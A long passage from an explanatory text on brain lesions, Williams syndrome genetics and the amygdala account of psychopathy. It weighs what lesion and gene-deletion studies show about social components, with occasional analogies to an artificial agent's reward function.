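Researchers can't choose when a person suffers brain damage, but they have damaged the amygdalae of macaque monkeys at different ages. Emery, Capitanio and colleagues (2001), in *The Effects of Bilateral Lesions of the Amygdala on Dyadic Social Interactions*, compared six adult males whose amygdalae were both damaged with six undamaged males. To cause the damage, they injected a toxin that kills cell bodies in the amygdala but spares nerve fibres passing through it. They then watched how each monkey behaved when paired with another.

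Normal adult macaques are wary of strangers. The monkeys with amygdala damage approached them in a friendly way almost immediately and showed fewer signs of tension. In one experiment, they showed no aggression towards unfamiliar males. Normal monkeys were also friendlier towards the monkeys with amygdala damage than towards other normal monkeys. Emery and colleagues propose that the amygdala acts as a brake on approaching a stranger until the monkey has judged whether the stranger is dangerous. The same idea could explain why people with amygdala damage rate strangers' faces as unusually trustworthy.

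Several of the same researchers then used the same toxin on infants. In *Increased Social Fear and Decreased Fear of Objects in Monkeys*, Prather, Lavenex and colleagues (2001) damaged the amygdalae of three macaques two weeks after birth and returned them to their mothers. Months later, these monkeys took food from beside a rubber snake or similar object as quickly as they took food on its own, while three undamaged monkeys hesitated. But they grimaced in fear and screamed more than the undamaged monkeys when they met other young monkeys.

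Early amygdala damage reduced fear of objects, as damage in adulthood does, but increased fear of other monkeys. Prather and colleagues suggest that the amygdala helps a young monkey learn what social signals mean, but does not store the knowledge. A monkey whose amygdala is damaged in adulthood can still use what it learned earlier. A monkey with damage from infancy may be frightened because it never learned to understand the complicated situation it is in. Its fear also shows that some other part of the brain can produce social fear, although Prather and colleagues could not say which.

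This explanation resembles the reward example, in which an agent keeps what it learned before the designer removed a term. However, each group had only three monkeys. The reported statistics imply that every monkey with amygdala damage screamed and grimaced more than every undamaged one. There are 20 ways to divide six monkeys into two groups of three, and two of them put the three that screamed and grimaced most in the same group. A result this extreme would therefore occur by chance 10% of the time, not the roughly 5% that the paper reports from an approximate test.

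A larger study, *The Impact of Early Amygdala Damage on Juvenile Rhesus Macaque Social Behavior* (Bliss-Moreau, Moadab and colleagues, 2013), supports the finding about fear but complicates the rest. It followed 24 monkeys that had surgery soon after birth: eight had their amygdala damaged, eight had their hippocampus damaged, and eight had a sham operation that left the brain alone. In their first year, the monkeys with amygdala damage showed more fear or submission than the other two groups when they met other monkeys. But they also made friendly signals, such as cooing and grunting, more often, both with familiar partners and with strangers.

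The differences were smaller when the monkeys were between about one and a half and two and a half years old. Those with amygdala damage now made fewer friendly and aggressive signals and spent less time interacting with monkeys they knew. The same early injury was therefore associated with more friendly signals at one age and fewer at another. Early and late damage clearly have opposite effects on social fear, but their effects on friendliness depend on when researchers test the monkeys.

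Age at testing confounds the whole comparison. The monkeys with late damage were adults when Emery and colleagues observed them, while those with early damage were infants or juveniles when tested. *Social Regulation of Negative Valence Systems During Development*, a review of several species, reports that amygdala lesions impair social behaviour in adult primates but not in infants, and suggests that the amygdala's social role changes with age. The monkeys also grew up differently. Those in the adult study had lived in half-acre enclosures with about 70 others, whereas Prather's infants lived in cages and, after weaning, saw one other young monkey for three hours a day. A fairer test would be to raise two groups the same way, damage the amygdala at birth in one and in adulthood in the other, and test both as adults.

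Cases of damage to the human prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suggest a similar difference between learning something and keeping it. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both had normal basic mental abilities and had grown up in stable homes, but they stole, lied and showed little guilt. People whose damage occurs in adulthood also make poor decisions and often behave badly, yet they can usually explain social rules and reason normally about moral dilemmas. The two people with early damage could not, and reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment. Anderson and colleagues concluded that early damage had prevented them from learning moral rules. Two people with different injuries are not enough to establish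 this, but the comparison suggests that studying only people damaged as adults would give a misleading picture of what the region contributes.

### Compensation in twins, monkeys, rats and songbirds

Damage at the same age can also have different effects, because the rest of the brain may or may not compensate. In 2012, Benjamin Becker and colleagues studied identical twins with Urbach–Wiethe disease, who had similarly extensive damage to both amygdalae. One twin had trouble recognising fear in faces. The other recognised it normally and had a social network of normal size. Like healthy people, this twin was also more easily startled while looking at frightening scenes.

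When the twin without these difficulties looked at fearful faces, brain scans showed unusually strong activity in parts of the premotor cortex and the parietal lobe. Becker and colleagues suggest that these areas had taken over some of the amygdala's functions. The scans don't prove this, since the extra activity might not have contributed to her better performance. Temporarily disrupting those areas would be a stronger test, because if they are right, she should then find fearful faces hard to recognise.

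Researchers might conclude from this twin alone that people don't need an amygdala to recognise fear, or from her sister alone that they do. The twins' genes and the extent of their amygdala damage were too similar to explain the difference in any obvious way.

Compensation also has limits. Kazama and Bachevalier (2013), in *Effects of Selective Neonatal Amygdala Damage on Concurrent Discrimination Learning*, tested five monkeys with amygdala damage from the first two weeks of life and four that had sham operations. The damaged monkeys learned normally which objects came with food. But when one of the foods lost its appeal, they had great difficulty switching to objects that came with another food, and they still had this difficulty at six years old. They behaved like the agent that keeps a high V after its reward has gone, although their fault was in using new information about a reward,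 not in the reward itself.

Early damage to a different region can have nearly the same effect. In *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior*, monkeys with early damage to part of the prefrontal cortex also failed to adjust their choices when a food lost its value. Like the monkeys with amygdala damage, they could still use a safety signal to control their fear. The two regions work together on such choices, so losing either can disrupt them. The damaged region therefore cannot be identified from this similar behaviour.

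Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas think compensation is less likely to succeed in genetic disorders than after an early injury to one part of the brain. Children often recover from an injury that would leave an adult with a lasting, selective problem, but a mutation probably affects many regions at once and may alter the brain's ability to reorganise itself. If so, even children with early injuries are an imperfect guide to children with genetic disorders.

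In 2015, Otchy and colleagues found that briefly silencing a brain region can also give misleading results, even though it might avoid compensation by letting researchers test the animal before the rest of its brain adjusts. Rats that had learned a precise pattern of movements performed it badly when the researchers temporarily silenced their motor cortex, yet rats could still perform such a skill after permanent damage to the same area. In songbirds, silencing a region called Nif severely disrupted the courtship song, but birds recovered their song within days after the researchers destroyed the region.

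Otchy and colleagues found that the song recovered because HVC, another region that controls song, adjusted to losing Nif's signals, not because the birds relearned the song. Suddenly silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity, but over the next few days both the activity and the song returned to normal. HVC had been able to produce the song without Nif all along, but not while it was adjusting to the sudden loss of input.

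Testing just after a part is lost may therefore exaggerate what the part does, because the loss also disturbs other parts, while testing later may understate it, because other parts have taken over. Testing at both times helps, but we also need to know why the behaviour recovered. If HVC had learned to do what Nif did, we could infer little from the recovery about Nif's earlier role. But HVC could already produce the song, so the recovery shows that Nif was not essential to a skill the bird had already learned.

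Temporary and permanent damage sometimes have similar effects. In *Chemogenetic Inhibition of the Amygdala Modulates Emotional Behavior Expression*, researchers used a drug to briefly quieten the amygdalae of infant macaques. The infants spent more time looking at the mouths of unfamiliar monkeys in videos, much as humans and monkeys with permanent amygdala damage do. Because the effect appears both immediately and long after damage, it is unlikely to come from a brief disturbance elsewhere in the brain or from slow compensation. The amygdala probably affects where a monkey looks on a face. However, early and late damage have opposite effects on social fear, and explaining this difference still requires taking into account what the monkeys had a chance to learn.

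## Williams syndrome and the effects of a multi-gene deletion

Nearly everyone with Williams syndrome is missing the same small piece of DNA, and most are strikingly friendly. The deletion also changes much more than friendliness, and because it is present from conception, it raises all the problems of early damage. Both points weaken the case that sociability is a separate component, even though the syndrome may look like the clearest evidence for it. That case assumes that losing a few genes can increase friendliness and leave the rest of the mind unchanged.

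### What the deletion does

The missing piece of chromosome 7 is at position 7q11.23. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, report that the piece is 1.5 million DNA letters long in about 95% of cases and 1.8 million in another 4%. They count 26 to 28 genes in the region.

The average IQ of people with Williams syndrome is usually between 50 and 60, although individuals range from 40 to 100, and their brains are 10% to 15% smaller than normal. Spatial tasks are especially hard for them. In *Heterogeneity of Social Approach Behaviour in Williams syndrome* (2013), Little, Riby and colleagues found that the IQ of 25 children averaged 66 on verbal tasks and 51 on mainly visual ones. The heart and blood vessels are often abnormal too. In *Is It Williams Syndrome?* (2009), Dai, Bellugi and colleagues report a narrowing of the main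 artery just above the heart in 75% of cases and high blood pressure in 50%.

Many people with Williams syndrome also have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and most have the non-social anxiety that GeneReviews describes. Social anxiety is rare, according to *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model*.

The heart disease isn't evidence against a sociability component, since a gene can affect both the heart and the brain. The effects on intelligence, attention and anxiety matter more, because any of them could change how someone treats a stranger.

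### The dispute about intact language

Psychologists have used Williams syndrome to argue that language and face recognition are separate mental components. Children with specific language impairment struggle with grammar despite normal intelligence, whereas people with Williams syndrome often speak well despite a low IQ. In 1999, the psychologist Steven Pinker called this a striking "genetic double dissociation", arguing that the genes of the first group impair grammar and spare intelligence, while those of the second do the reverse. Other researchers thought the syndrome left face recognition intact, because people with it score in the normal range on standard tests.

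Karmiloff-Smith (2001), in *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes*, reports her team's closer tests of face recognition in people with Williams syndrome. They did as well as the comparison group on items that can be solved from a single feature, such as the eyes, but performed at chance on items that require attention to how the features are arranged. Most people find upside-down faces harder to recognise, but people with the syndrome did equally well either way up. Their brain activity showed the same response to human faces, monkey faces and cars, whereas other people's responses differed between the three.

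Karmiloff-Smith also reports serious delays and many difficulties in language. In 1999, Paterson and colleagues compared infants who had Williams syndrome with infants of the same age and mental level who had Down syndrome. The results did not match the pattern in adults:

| | Infants | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Both groups were equally delayed in understanding language | People with Williams syndrome do clearly better |
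| Number | Only those with Williams syndrome noticed when two objects became three | People with Down syndrome do better at arithmetic |

Adults' pattern of strengths in language and number was not present from the start. The evidence for this is stronger for language than for number, because noticing a third object is very different from doing arithmetic, so the reversal in number may partly reflect the change of task.

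The contrast that Pinker noticed still holds despite these findings. People with Williams syndrome are better at language than at spatial tasks, and if they also have better grammar than children with specific language impairment, the two groups still form a crossed pair. But Pinker's conclusion also needs Residual Normality, and the results on faces and infants count against it, because the deletion did not leave a normal language or face module untouched.

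### How friendly, and compared with whom?

Claims about sociability in the syndrome rest partly on a test in which people look at photographs of strangers and rate how willing they would be to approach them. In an early study that *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* describes, 26 people with Williams syndrome and 26 healthy people of similar age rated 42 faces from −2 to +2. Half were faces that most people find approachable ("positive") and half were faces that most people would avoid ("negative"). Little and colleagues compare average ratings from several studies:

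| Group | Positive faces | Negative faces |
|---|---|---|
| 26 typical adults | 1.06 | −1.12 |
| 26 people with the syndrome (Jones and colleagues, 2000) | 1.32 | −0.54 |
| 27 people with the syndrome (Martens and colleagues, 2009) | 1.20 | −0.50 |
| 25 children with the syndrome (Little and colleagues) | 1.28 | 0.66 |

In the Jones and Martens studies, people with Williams syndrome rated faces differently from typical adults, mainly when the faces were negative. The gap for negative faces was about 0.5 standard deviations in the Jones study and 0.9 in the Martens study, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for positive faces. People with Williams syndrome were less wary of unfriendly-looking faces than typical adults were, but on average they still preferred not to approach them.

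The children in the last row were willing to approach even the negative faces. However, Little and colleagues had no comparison group of children, and typical children might also give higher ratings than adults.

A comparison group can match people with the syndrome by chronological age or by mental age, which is the age at which an average child does equally well on an intelligence test. One traditional formula is

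mental age = chronological age × IQ / 100

A 15-year-old with an IQ of 53 has a mental age of about 8. If he is more trusting than other 15-year-olds, he may simply be as trusting as an 8-year-old. Comparing him with 8-year-olds rules out this explanation, but he has had almost twice as long as they have to learn about strangers. A single mental age also hides his uneven abilities. With the verbal and visual IQs that Little and colleagues report, a 15-year-old would have a mental age of nearly 10 on one and under 8 on the other.

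In *Williams syndrome hypersociability*, Capitão, Sampaio and colleagues (2011) compared 15 people with the syndrome, aged 15 on average, with 15 typical people of the same age and 15 typical children of about the same mental age. The result sometimes depended on the comparison group. People with the syndrome recognised happy faces less well than others of their own age, but not significantly less well than the younger children. They recognised frightened faces less well than either group, with 63% correct compared with 91% and 85%.

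Capitão and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness to approach strangers between people with Williams syndrome and either comparison group. Group membership accounted for less than 1% of the variation in average ratings. But with 15 people per group, a real difference of half a standard deviation would produce a significant result less than a third of the time, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for negative faces in the Jones study.

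Frigerio and colleagues (2006) found a different pattern, in which people with Williams syndrome rated happy faces as more approachable than both comparison groups did, and negative faces as less approachable. Capitão and colleagues suggest that the type of photograph may explain some of the disagreement between studies, since Jones and Martens used natural expressions instead of posed emotions.

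Direct observation gives clearer evidence of unusual friendliness. Dai and colleagues describe a study of eight three-year-olds with Williams syndrome and eight children with Down syndrome, matched for chronological and mental age. The children with Williams syndrome spent less time far from the adults and made more eye contact with an unfamiliar adult. Age and general ability cannot easily explain this difference, but the groups were small and Down syndrome has social effects of its own.

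### Stronger drive, weaker self-control or attraction to faces

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people with Williams syndrome approach strangers. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* (2012) lists a stronger drive for social contact, stronger emotional responses to others, and a lack of social fear, which some researchers connect with unusual amygdala responses. Others have suggested weak self-control or a strong attraction to faces.

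A stronger drive could correspond to a larger social reward, but weak self-control would be a different kind of change. Suppose a child approaches a stranger whenever the appeal exceeds a threshold. If the appeal is 3 and the threshold is 4, she stays where she is. She would walk over if the appeal rose to 5 or the threshold fell to 2. Watching her with strangers would not reveal which had changed, but a lower threshold should also make her impulsive in situations that don't involve people.

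In *The neuropsychological basis of hypersociability in Williams and Down syndrome* (2007), Porter, Coltheart and Langdon favour weak self-control as the explanation for hypersociability in Williams syndrome. They compare people with Williams syndrome to patients with frontal lobe damage, who may know that they shouldn't talk to strangers but do it anyway. Their participants with Williams syndrome recognised emotions about as well as their general ability would predict, and their ratings of strangers were not unusual, but they did worse than expected on a test of holding back a response.

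Little and colleagues looked for the same connection within the syndrome. They showed children pictures of suns and moons and asked them to say "moon" for each sun and "sun" for each moon. A score close to zero means that a child was nearly as fast as when naming the pictures normally, and a more negative score means weaker self-control. A statistical program then sorted the 25 children into four groups with similar scores:

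| Number of children | Willingness to approach (0 to 4) | Self-control score | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.13 | −0.06 | 54 |
| 8 | 2.74 | −0.18 | 63 |
| 8 | 3.21 | −0.32 | 53 |
| 4 | 3.95 | −0.66 | 41 |

The groups with weaker self-control were more willing to approach strangers. IQ does not explain the whole pattern, because the groups with average IQs of 54 and 53 differed considerably in both respects. Skill at recognising emotions showed no such trend.

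Still, this is weak evidence that poor self-control causes the friendliness. The most willing group had only four children, who also had the lowest IQs. The children rated photographs, so the test measured what they said they wanted to do, whereas poor self-control should mainly affect whether they act on those wishes. And an impulsive child might say "yes, definitely" to almost any question.

The children with Williams syndrome may not have had unusual self-control for their mental age. Their average age was 9.5 and their average IQ was 55, which gives a mental age of about 5. Little and colleagues mention that typical four- and five-year-olds get similar scores on the sun and moon task.

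Capitão and colleagues tested self-control by asking people to press a key for 90 of 100 pictures or letters and hold back for the other 10. People with Williams syndrome pressed the key by mistake no more often than either comparison group. Capitão and colleagues caution that self-control may fail in a real encounter even if it succeeds in a structured test.

In eye-tracking studies, people with Williams syndrome look at faces, especially the eyes, for unusually long periods, which gives some support to the idea that faces attract them. In *Social approach in preschool children with Williams syndrome*, Dodd and Porter tested whether this attraction leads them to approach strangers. They watched ten preschoolers with the syndrome meet a stranger whose face was either visible or covered. The children behaved unusually towards the stranger even when they could not see the face, so the behaviour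 does not require a visible face.

A stronger social drive should make other people's responses more effective rewards for learning. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (2023) reports a benefit of this kind. But the result is also compatible with poor self-control, since someone could have both, so it is still unclear whether the syndrome involves a stronger social reward.

People with Williams syndrome are unusually friendly but often struggle to form friendships. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (2024) describes strong social motivation combined with poor social understanding. "Sociability" would therefore be a misleading name for whatever the deletion strengthens.

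### People with the same deletion differ

People with Williams syndrome differ greatly from one another, which the average profile does not show. The 25 children in the study by Little and colleagues had average ratings between 1.9 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Parents interviewed for *Parent insights into atypicalities of social approach behaviour in Williams syndrome* (Lough, Rodgers and colleagues, 2016) also gave considerably varied accounts of how their children approached others. *Autistic Disorder in Patients with Williams-Beuren Syndrome* reports that some people with the syndrome also have autism. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* (2026) notes that some people with the syndrome have social difficulties that overlap with the criteria for autism but may have other causes.

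The deletion does not set friendliness to a particular level, since people with the same deletion differ in social behaviour. Other genes might explain these differences, so researchers read the protein-coding parts of the genome in 85 people with the syndrome. *Exome sequencing of 85 Williams–Beuren syndrome cases rules out coding variation* concludes that variation in those parts does not explain much of the remaining variation in social behaviour. The causes may instead include DNA outside those parts, upbringing or chance events in development.

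### GTF2I and people with partial deletions

A few people lack only some of the genes usually deleted in Williams syndrome. If someone lacks most of them but isn't unusually friendly, losing the genes that person kept may contribute to the friendliness seen in the syndrome.

Dai and colleagues studied a girl who had lost all the genes in the region typically deleted in Williams syndrome except GTF2I, which lies near one end. She had the facial features, small stature and artery problems of the syndrome, and she did badly at assembling blocks and objects. But she did not rush up to strangers. When she was two and a half, her parents' ratings of her general sociability and her approach to strangers were 2.6 and 2.4 standard deviations below the average for children with the full deletion. In an observed session, she spent far more time away from an unfamiliar adult than those children did.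 Dai and colleagues suggest that losing a copy of GTF2I contributes to the unusual friendliness seen in Williams syndrome.

However, the girl differed from the others in more than friendliness. She had an IQ of 78, no delay in language, and neither the short attention span nor the anxiety that often accompany the syndrome. Any of these differences could explain her more cautious behaviour. Dai and colleagues checked whether intelligence was responsible and found almost no correlation between IQ and approach to strangers in 20 people with the syndrome (r = 0.03). But with so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5, and none of them had an IQ above 66.

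An earlier claim about spatial ability shows the risk of drawing conclusions from such cases. In 1996, geneticists linked spatial difficulties to LIMK1, another gene in the region, after studying a family in which some members lacked a copy of it and of a neighbouring gene. According to Karmiloff-Smith, the press announced a gene for spatial cognition. Her team then examined four people who also lacked a copy of LIMK1, and none had the gap between language and spatial ability typical of the syndrome. One was an engineering student, and another was a girl with well above normal intelligence who lacked 13 of the 17 genes then known in the region. Losing LIMK1 is therefore not enough to cause the syndrome's spatial problems, though it may contribute to them.

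Other partial deletions give conflicting evidence about GTF2I. Karmiloff-Smith, Broadbent and colleagues (2012), in *Social Cognition in Williams Syndrome*, compared a girl whose deletion covered 24 of the 28 genes with a boy whose deletion covered only four, at the end of the region where GTF2I lies. The girl had some of the social profile of Williams syndrome, while the boy's profile was closer to autism. Broadbent, Farran and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic contributions to visuospatial cognition in Williams syndrome*, describe what appear to be the same two children. The girl had kept both copies of GTF2I and the boy had lost part of one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if losing GTF2I produced the social profile. But the boy's deletion also extended beyond the usual region to HIP1, a gene that other studies have linked to autism.

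In *Mapping Genetically Controlled Neural Circuits of Social Behavior and Visuo-Motor Integration*, Hoeft, Dai and colleagues (2014) studied eight people with partial deletions. They linked willingness to approach others to a different part of the region, which includes LIMK1 but not GTF2I. Every partial deletion removes several genes at once, and the people who have them also differ in other ways, so someone who lacked only GTF2I would be more informative.

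Evidence from the general population more strongly supports a role for GTF2I. Crespi and Hurd (2014) found that common variants of the gene are associated with Williams-like traits in healthy people (*Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*). Chen and colleagues add that changes in GTF2I and its neighbour GTF2IRD1 probably explain why domestic dogs are much more sociable than wolves.

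### Mice and the opposite duplication

Researchers can remove a single gene in mice, which solves the problem of partial deletions. Mice with only one copy of Gtf2i, the mouse version of the gene, are unusually sociable. Increasing the gene's activity in the hippocampus of mice with the full deletion partly reversed both their unusual sociability and their movement problems. In *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model shows Gtf2ird1‐mediated rescue*, Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues (2023) restored the neighbouring gene Gtf2ird1 in a similar experiment. The mice improved on some tests of movement and sensation but remained unusually sociable.

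These experiments are the best evidence that losing Gtf2i can itself increase sociability. But Chen and colleagues report that mice without Dnajc30, another gene from the region, also take more interest in unfamiliar mice. Losing one copy of Gtf2i also affects more than sociability, since mice with only one copy are more anxious, less coordinated and more sensitive to sound.

Some people have an extra copy of the region instead of a missing one. The autism seen in some of them partly fits the idea that having one copy makes people very sociable and having three makes them withdrawn. But Chen and colleagues also report anxiety, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and intellectual disability in both groups, which an effect on sociability alone would not explain.

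The mouse results fit less well with the idea that sociability changes steadily with the number of gene copies. Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017), in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, compared mice with one, two and three copies of Gtf2i. Mice with one copy were more sociable than those with the usual two, but mice with three were not less sociable. One copy may be too few for some process that two copies fully support, in which case a third would make little difference.

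### Why a gene for sociability is not a module

If future studies establish that losing one copy of GTF2I makes people friendlier, they will have identified a cause of friendliness, but not a part of the mind that produces it. The gene encodes a protein that regulates many other genes and has roles in embryonic development, cell division and the growth of nerve fibres. An animal should survive the loss of a sociability module, but mouse embryos with no copy of Gtf2i die.

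Karmiloff-Smith, in *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), gives a useful comparison from a family in Costa Rica in which half the members went deaf, beginning at about age 10. Geneticists traced the deafness to a mutation in one gene. Newspapers announced a gene for hearing, but the gene helps control actin, a protein that gives cells throughout the body their structure. The mutation weakened the gene's product only slightly, and most cells still functioned. The hair cells of the inner ear failed because they need to be especially rigid, so the mutation impaired only hearing even though the gene was not specific to hearing.

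GTF2I could affect sociability indirectly too. In 2019, Barak and colleagues deleted both copies of Gtf2i in mice, but only in excitatory neurons of the forebrain, which make other neurons more likely to fire. The mice became more sociable and more anxious, and had trouble with fine movements. They also had less myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres. Drugs that improve myelination or compensate for its loss reduced the behavioural problems. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* (2025) finds that the gene's protein acts on DNA that controls two genes involved in making myelin.

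Nerve fibres throughout the brain need myelin, so it is not a social component. Perhaps the circuits that restrain a mouse from approaching a stranger depend especially on fast signals, as hair cells depend on rigidity. Alternatively, the mouse might learn less well from unpleasant encounters. In either case, its reward function might be normal, so an engineer could not copy the effect by increasing a social reward.

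To find a component an engineer could use, researchers would have to trace the gene's effect to a particular circuit. They could then change that circuit in an adult mouse with normal myelin and see whether the mouse approached strangers more readily without becoming anxious or clumsy. They would also need to test whether the mouse found contact with other mice more rewarding, in which case it should work harder to reach them, or was slower to hold itself back.

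## Amygdala damage and psychopathy as evidence for a missing part

The deletion that causes Williams syndrome affects the whole body from conception, so researchers can't easily tell which change makes people friendly. Amygdala damage seems easier to interpret because a scan shows what the patient has lost. If the amygdala were a module for wariness, or for concern about other people's distress, everyone who lost it should change socially in the same way. Some researchers attribute psychopathy to a faulty amygdala, but S.M., a patient who has lost both amygdalae, cares deeply about other people.

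### Trust and fear after amygdala damage

In 1998, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues showed photographs of strangers to three people with complete damage to both amygdalae and asked how approachable and trustworthy the strangers seemed. All three gave higher ratings than healthy people did, especially to the faces that healthy people trusted least. People with Williams syndrome also differ from others mainly in how they rate unfriendly-looking faces.

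The three patients made normal judgements when they had a verbal description of a person instead of a photograph. They still knew what an untrustworthy person was like, and they weren't inclined to trust just anybody. Turning up a general "trust" setting in an artificial agent wouldn't reproduce this pattern, because the agent would also trust a person described as a swindler.

In 2005, Adolphs and colleagues found a likely reason for S.M.'s trouble with frightened faces. She rarely looked at people's eyes, whatever their expression. This mattered most for fear because wide eyes are its clearest sign, whereas a smile is easy to see in the mouth. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as healthy people did. Without that instruction, she stopped looking at the eyes and again failed to recognise fear. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related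 prejudice*, trouble using threatening information from the eyes may also explain the high trust ratings.

A neuropsychologist could reasonably have inferred from S.M.'s original scores that the amygdala carries out fear recognition. But S.M. could recognise fear when told to look at the eyes, so she still had that ability. She lacked whatever normally draws people's gaze to the eyes.

According to the same review, S.M. could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces but not a frightened one. Someone who had rarely looked at frightened eyes might well not know how to draw them. People whose amygdala damage came later in life recognise fear normally, so the amygdala may matter more for learning what fear looks like than for recognising it afterwards.

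S.M. also shows no fear of the things that frighten most people. Science Friday's *What Scared the Fearless Woman?* describes the first scare of her adult life, in an experiment that Justin Feinstein and colleagues published in 2013. S.M. and two other people with Urbach–Wiethe disease inhaled gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three had panic attacks, compared with three of 12 healthy volunteers. If the six people who panicked had been a random selection from the 15, the chance that they included all three patients would have been about 4%.

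People can feel intense fear without an amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues distinguish fear of threats in the outside world, which S.M. lacks, from fear that starts inside the body. Similarly, a smoke detector with a broken sensor can still sound its siren when someone presses the test button.

The other two patients were the identical twins who differed in how well they recognised frightened faces. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, asked them to find one emotional face in a crowd. Sixteen healthy people found angry faces faster than happy ones, while the twins found happy faces faster. The twins therefore look different on one test of threat and similar on another. *Memory and Self* reports that people with selective amygdala damage generally have trouble identifying what is socially or emotionally important,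 but that they vary widely.

### Damage to one part of the amygdala

The amygdala is a cluster of smaller groups of neurons. The basolateral amygdala receives information from the senses and the cortex, and the central-medial amygdala helps trigger rapid reactions such as freezing. Some South African patients with Urbach–Wiethe disease have damage only to the basolateral part.

In 2012, David Terburg and colleagues tested five of these patients and found nearly the opposite of S.M.'s problem. The patients looked at the eyes of frightened faces for longer than healthy people did and recognised fear better. They also reacted more strongly to frightened faces shown too briefly to notice consciously.

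One possible explanation, suggested by experiments on rodents, is that the basolateral part of the amygdala restrains the rest of the threat system. Suppose the central-medial part raises alertness to threat by 5 and the basolateral part lowers it by 3, for a total of 2. Losing only the basolateral part would raise the total to 5, while losing both parts would reduce it to 0. Amygdala damage could therefore make a person more or less alert to threat, depending on how far the damage extends.

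Results on generosity are also hard to explain by a single missing part. In 2013, Jack van Honk and colleagues had patients with basolateral damage play a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. The patients sent nearly twice as much as healthy people did. They did not expect to get more back, did not think people more trustworthy, and did not take unusual risks when no one else was involved. The patients with complete damage in the 1998 study did think strangers more trustworthy, so the two groups may seem trusting for different reasons.

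A different task made patients with basolateral damage look less generous. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a review from 2026, reports that they gave less than healthy people and showed steeper social discounting, which is the tendency to give up less for people who are less close. Psychologists often describe this with the formula

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here V is the most that someone would give up for anybody, N is how distant the other person is (1 for the closest friend or relative, 100 for a stranger), and v is what they would give up for that person. The discount rate k sets how quickly generosity falls with distance. If V is $60, someone with a k of 0.02 would give up $30 for the fiftieth closest person, while someone with a k of 0.1 would give up only $10.

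An engineer looking for a generosity component in the basolateral amygdala could not tell from these results whether removing it makes people more or less generous. Van Honk and colleagues think this region helps people choose actions based on their consequences. If so, patients with damage there would rely more on impulse, which might be generous in one task and selfish in another. This explanation would reconcile the results, but it could also fit almost any others.

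Damage to the basolateral amygdala affects more than social behaviour. Morgan, Terburg and colleagues (2012), in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Working Memory after Basolateral Amygdala Damage*, report that it improved working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. This may be because emotional signals from the amygdala normally interfere with the prefrontal cortex. Removing a part can therefore make a person better at a task. Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues (2018), in *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape*, studied people and rodents and concluded that quick escape from danger depends on this region. The same damage seems to make people notice fear more readily but respond to danger less effectively.

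Very few people have such selective damage, and these experiments probably tested some of the same patients. An unusual trait in one or two of them could influence several of the published results.

### What a lesion removes besides its target

Urbach–Wiethe disease is valuable to researchers because most injuries to the amygdala are much less selective. *Memory and Self* gives the usual cause as encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain that also damages other regions. Even an injury confined to the amygdala can be misleading, because nerve fibres that connect other regions may run through the damaged area.

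For decades, researchers removed the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, from monkeys by suction. The monkeys then had trouble with reversal learning, in which two objects swap roles and the one that used to hide food no longer does. They also reacted abnormally to snakes. Many researchers concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex lets animals control their emotions and stop doing things that no longer bring a reward.

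In 2013, Peter Rudebeck and colleagues instead damaged the orbitofrontal cortex with the kind of toxin that Emery's and Prather's groups used on the amygdala, which spares the fibres passing through. Their monkeys performed normally on reversal learning and reacted normally to snakes, but still had trouble adjusting their choices when a food lost its value. A follow-up experiment traced the problems seen in earlier studies to damaged fibres passing through or near the orbitofrontal cortex. The earlier researchers had attributed those problems to the loss of the cortex itself.

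Researchers can't use such a toxin on people. Strokes, tumours and surgery destroy fibres along with cells, and calcium deposits may too. S.M.'s lack of interest in people's eyes could therefore come partly from severed connections between other regions.

A lesion also changes how distant regions work. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* compares brain scans of five people with basolateral amygdala damage and 12 healthy people, taken while they looked at threatening faces and bodies. The patients had less activity in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, and more in several parts of the prefrontal cortex. Their behaviour reflects all these changes, so it does not directly show what the basolateral amygdala used to do.

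Rudebeck's results are also relevant to psychopathy. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory that people with psychopathy are slow to change their behaviour when its consequences change because of a fault in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. One piece of evidence for the theory is that patients with damage there have similar trouble with reversal learning. But their injuries usually destroy fibres too, so the similarity is weak evidence about the cortex itself. Deming and colleagues add that these patients rarely have the full set of psychopathic traits.

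### The amygdala account of psychopathy

James Blair, whose learning task Berg used, developed the best-known version of the idea that an amygdala fault causes psychopathy. Most children find other people's distress unpleasant. If a child hits someone who then cries, the amygdala helps the child connect the unpleasant feeling with hitting, and the child becomes less likely to hit again. Blair thinks this learning is weak in children who go on to develop psychopathy.

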